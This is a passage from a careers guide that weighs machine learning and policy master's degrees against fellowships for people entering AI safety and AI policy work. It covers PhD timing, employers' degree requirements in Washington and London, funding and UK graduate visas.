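People can also do most of what advisers suggest and still fail to find a job. One software developer with five years' experience left the profession in 2023, won scholarships for a policy master's in Canada, wrote a thesis on AI crises and completed a government placement. The developer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to organisations connected with a major international report on AI safety, but got no interviews. The developer later blamed a shortage of jobs in Canada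 and a CV with little hard policy experience. One application had asked about past work in AI governance, and the developer couldn't answer well. Technical employers may be more open to outsiders than policy employers, but they ask for past work too.

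## The case for a master's degree

A master's in machine learning makes most sense for somebody who is strong in mathematics or science but can't yet do machine learning research. Imperial College London interviewed a mathematics graduate who took its one-year MSc in Artificial Intelligence after reading about AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want) and deciding to work on it. The course accepted good mathematicians who had studied little computer science. The graduate turned the MSc dissertation into a paper, stayed on for a PhD and, in its first year, did an internship on AI manipulation.

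The university chose to publish this story, and the graduate had worked on interpretable machine learning at the University of York before the course. Someone that committed might well have got into research without the degree.

### What a machine learning degree offers

A taught course gives newcomers a syllabus, deadlines and classmates, which people studying alone often lack. It also makes them learn things they may never use. A student on the University of Oxford's one-year statistics master's praised most of the teaching but found about a third of the material dry. The course covered little of the recent progress in deep learning, and its practical work used R, whereas safety engineers mostly use Python. That account is several years old, and the course may have changed since. Still, a fellowship or a free curriculum such as ARENA can concentrate on the skills that safety teams use.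 This is largely why the research engineer who ranks fellowships above degrees calls a degree the "second-class option".

People who can't get into a fellowship may still get onto a degree course, though perhaps not a famous one. The Oxford student put the acceptance rate at about one in fifteen, only slightly higher than the one in eighteen at MATS.

A master's student can also use a student loan to fund self-study. The research engineer suggests living on the loan while working through ARENA alongside the degree. But the student has to pay the course fee first, and at the University of Oxford the home fee alone would cover roughly nine to twelve months of living costs for somebody studying independently. The loan therefore mainly helps people who couldn't raise the money any other way.

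They also need spare time. The Oxford student could do most of the work in the two or three months before the exams because of extensive earlier experience with machine learning. The Imperial College London graduate remembers an intense workload and little free time. The plan suits students who already know much of the material.

The dissertation is the part of the course most like a research job. The Imperial graduate proposed their own project, which added methods for modelling logical argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its output). Proposing it helped the graduate grow as an independent researcher, but the graduate now says the ideas were "not particularly good" and sees advantages in a more concrete project. Most students would probably learn more by joining a supervisor's existing project. According to the Oxford student,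 most professors there were keen to take on master's students during the year. A fellowship project is usually shorter, but its mentor works on safety, and a university can't promise a supervisor who does.

A well-known university's name matters less for technical jobs, since most advertised safety engineer jobs require no more than a bachelor's degree. The research engineer thinks credentials matter more for the most competitive positions, but that impressive papers serve the same purpose. The Oxford student expected the university's name to help most if a graduate later left technical machine learning.

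The Imperial graduate also wanted to be in London, near important organisations and events. A British resident can get that without a degree by renting a room there. The research engineer lives in Christchurch, New Zealand, travels regularly to meet people, and says safety co-working spaces accept far more visitors than they turn away. Overseas students benefit more from the location because the course comes with permission to live in the country.

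Zeng (2025), in *Which Graduate Programs Will Best Set Me Up for a Career*, ranked nine programmes, giving location a lot of weight. Berkeley and Stanford came first because of their safety communities, followed by MIT, Columbia, UCLA, UC San Diego, Cambridge, Oxford and Michigan. The ranking was one applicant's tentative guess, and Zeng wasn't sure how much professors' research interests should count when choosing a master's. Only Columbia had made an offer. Its deadline for accepting was 10 March, weeks before many of the other programmes would decide, and accepting and then withdrawing would have cost $4,000.

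Zeng already had a bachelor's in computer science and physics. For somebody with that background, a second computer science degree mainly adds research experience and contacts. MATS offers both in Berkeley and pays a stipend, so it would be the better choice for anyone who can get in.

### Reference letters and the PhD calendar

Some people want a master's mainly as a bridge to a PhD. One mathematics and physics graduate, choosing between a master's and an immediate PhD in pure mathematics, thought the master's might be better because it left room for a later PhD closer to AI. Such students often lack a strong research reference, and a one-year course provides one late in the year.

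Many PhD programmes had a deadline of 15 December for entry in autumn 2025, and some closed earlier, according to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*. If later rounds keep similar dates, a student who starts a one-year British master's in autumn 2027 faces this calendar:

| Date | Stage | Who can write a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Early October 2027 | The course begins | Undergraduate tutors and past employers |
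| Early to mid-December 2027 | PhD applications close for autumn 2028 | The same people, plus lecturers who have known the student for eight to ten weeks |
| March 2028 at Cambridge, the third term at Oxford | The student begins the research project or agrees on a supervisor | A supervisor who has seen little so far |
| Late summer 2028 | The student finishes the dissertation | The supervisor, with a whole project to describe |
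| Early to mid-December 2028 | PhD applications close for autumn 2029 | The supervisor |

The supervisor's letter therefore helps with PhD entry in autumn 2029, a year after the master's ends. A five-year PhD would then finish in 2034, two years later than if the student applied in December 2026. Anybody who can already get good letters should probably apply for the PhD now.

A summer fellowship can lead to a recommendation letter sooner than a master's. Someone who spends twelve weeks with a research mentor in summer 2027 can have a letter by that December and start a PhD in autumn 2028. Students who take a one-year master's can shorten the wait by offering to help a professor from the first week of term, although a letter based on eight weeks of part-time work won't be very detailed. Otherwise, they have a year between the two degrees, and a safety job or fellowship would be a good use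 of it.

### Policy degrees in Washington

Policy employers care more about degrees than technical employers do, especially in Washington. 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* draws partly on conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals. It covers public policy, international relations and security studies, where a full-time degree usually takes two years, with an internship between the first and second. Think tanks and federal agencies tend to expect a graduate degree, while Congress is more flexible. But many people move between these institutions, so lacking a graduate degree may become a problem later for someone who starts in Congress.

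The guide's figures suggest that a graduate degree helps people advance, though many people advance without one. At the top grade of the main federal pay scale, 32% of staff have a master's or equivalent and 14% a doctorate, but 42.5% have only an undergraduate degree. These figures include jobs unrelated to policy. 80,000 Hours warns of a selection effect, since the abilities and family support that help people succeed also help them get degrees. At think tanks founded before 1960, 53% of scholars had a PhD, compared with 13% at those founded after 1980.

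Recent adverts show a similar split between junior and senior jobs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, advertised for junior *Research Analysts* and for a *Frontier AI Research Lead* to lead a team. The research nonprofit RAND has advertised for an *AI Policy Resident* (2026) and, in a more technical post, for research scientists. GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, hires *Research Scholars* in Washington and London. The British government has advertised for a *Strategy Lead* and a *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* at the AI Security Institute, and for a *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* at the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology.

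| Employer and post | Where | What the employer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, research analyst | Washington | Bachelor's degree and 2 years' experience; master's preferred |
| CSET, frontier AI lead | Washington | Master's, law degree or PhD |
| RAND, AI policy resident, lower grade | Washington preferred | PhD, or master's and 3 years' experience, or bachelor's and 5 years |
| RAND, research scientist, lowest grade | Washington and elsewhere | Master's, or bachelor's and 1 year's experience |
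| GovAI, research scholar | London or Washington | "no educational requirements"; some relevant expertise |
| AI Security Institute, strategy lead | UK government | "Deep understanding of how Whitehall works"; experience of working across government |
| AI Security Institute, delivery adviser | UK government | Behaviours and experience |
| Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, engagement officer | UK government | Curiosity and initiative; policy experience desirable |

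RAND counts a master's as two years of work in one advert and one year in the other. A two-year American degree therefore gets a junior applicant to RAND's minimum no sooner than a relevant job would. Neither advert sets a minimum length for a master's, so a one-year British degree could save a year under the first. During two years of work, a CSET analyst earns $144,000 to $160,000, whereas Georgetown's two-year security studies degree cost about $88,300 in tuition at 2023–24 prices. Some students pay much less, and Princeton and Yale charge their policy students no tuition.

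The stronger reason to study in Washington is access to people and jobs. Many policy jobs are never advertised, according to 80,000 Hours, and some employers take only graduate students as interns. In autumn 2026, CSET was recruiting for three research assistant posts open only to current Georgetown master's students. Many teachers at Washington's policy schools also work in policy, so students meet possible employers in class.

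The teaching itself may be less useful to somebody with a technical degree. One public policy student who had majored in applied mathematics found the compulsory economics and statistics "pretty redundant". *Policy school can be a really good deal* is more favourable, reporting that students take free classes in other faculties and often say the coursework changed their career goals. A course with few compulsory classes and plenty on AI, cybersecurity or export controls would suit people with quantitative degrees better.

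Most people should work before starting a policy master's. 80,000 Hours recommends one to three years, partly so that people who turn out to dislike policy work find out before paying for the degree. The average policy master's student is about 26 and has roughly three years of experience. Going sooner makes more sense for people who are sure about policy but can't get a relevant job without the degree. Career changers who have already worked for several years can use the degree as a "career reset". 80,000 Hours thinks belief in short AI timelines is rarely a decisive reason to avoid a policy master's. That seems right for somebody who can work while studying, but two full years away from policy work is a long time if AI may transform the world within seven.

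### Policy jobs in London

London employers seem to care less about the degree and more about knowing how government works. One person studied public policy at King's College London, wrote a dissertation on AI policy and then joined the civil service. The graduate said the master's wasn't necessary for this but had probably led to a job one pay grade higher, partly because of experience gained on the course and partly because there was plenty of time to apply for jobs instead of taking the first offer.

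The graduate was still happy with the decision. The course taught them research methods they doubted they could have learned alone, and it kept open the options of working at a think tank or doing a PhD. They regretted the expense, because the civil service will pay for an employee's master's if there is a reasonable business case.

Another applicant, with about six years of work experience, turned down an offer from King's for a master's in science and international security. The applicant had looked up graduates of similar courses on LinkedIn and found that many had gone into jobs more junior than the applicant's own. Anyone considering a policy degree can make the same check in an evening. It can show that a course rarely leads to the sort of job they want, though not what the graduates would have done without the degree. It might have helped the software developer who got no interviews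 after a policy master's in Canada.

### Policy fellowships and employer-paid study

A policy fellowship offers experience and contacts without tuition fees. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* pays $21,000 for three months of supervised research in Washington, and its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* pays £12,000 for the same period in London. Neither strictly requires a degree. Fellows could also use their research as the writing sample that RAND and CSET ask for.

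The Horizon Fellowship is closer to a first job. It funds one to two years of full-time policy work at a federal agency, congressional office or think tank, according to Rutgers University. Its organisers value "attitude, abilities, and knowledge more than formal credentials" (*2026 Horizon Fellowship*), and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) encourages current students and recent graduates to apply. Horizon also runs a virtual career accelerator for people who need help or money while moving into AI policy (La Follette School of Public Affairs, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, 2026).

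80,000 Hours regards internships and fellowships as complements to a master's, because they don't provide the credential that some senior posts require. This is a good reason to get the degree eventually, but only a weak reason to get it first. Applications for Horizon's 2027 cohort and GovAI's Washington fellowship have closed, while US policy degrees usually take applications between December and February. Someone deciding in December 2026 could apply for a degree now, apply for the next fellowships when they open, and ask the university to defer their place if they get a fellowship.

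Part-time study lets people earn a master's degree while they keep working. *Should you pursue an MA degree in International Relations* describes a think-tank researcher in Washington who needed a master's to be promoted. The researcher won a scholarship worth 55% of the tuition at Johns Hopkins University and kept working full-time to stay out of debt. The researcher sees the requirement as a costly form of gatekeeping, and considers a full scholarship or a planned career change a good reason to get the degree, career advancement only an "okay" one, and not knowing what else to do a bad one.

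Employers may pay too. About 90% of US universities cover at least part of their employees' graduate tuition, according to 80,000 Hours, which gives the example of working at CSET while studying at Georgetown. Defence contractors and consulting firms often contribute $5,000 to $10,000 a year, though usually in return for staying several years. For someone who can already get an analyst's job, working while the employer helps pay is probably the best way to do a policy master's.

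### Visas for international students

A British master's also gives overseas students time to look for work in the UK. The government's *Graduate visa* lets them stay for two years if they apply by 31 December 2026, and for 18 months if they apply after that. PhD graduates still get three years. Applicants must be in the UK on a student visa and have completed an eligible course. They pay £937 plus a healthcare surcharge of usually £1,035 a year, or roughly £2,500 for an 18-month stay.

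The visa allows most kinds of work, self-employment and job hunting. Holders can't extend it, but they may be able to switch to another visa, such as the skilled worker visa. A student who starts in October 2027 and gets the visa in autumn 2028 could stay until about spring 2030. That would cover the gap before a PhD starting in autumn 2029.

Some jobs have requirements beyond permission to work. The AI Security Institute applies civil service nationality rules to its non-technical posts. Commonwealth citizens, such as Indian or Nigerian graduates, meet these rules, but American or Chinese graduates would usually need settled status or another exemption. Some posts also need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence. Students who move to the UK for a one-year master's won't have that until about a year after finishing. GovAI can sponsor visas in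 the UK but only in exceptional cases in the US, and CSET doesn't sponsor its research analysts. Overseas students who hope to work in Washington should find out how they would get permission to stay before paying for a degree there.
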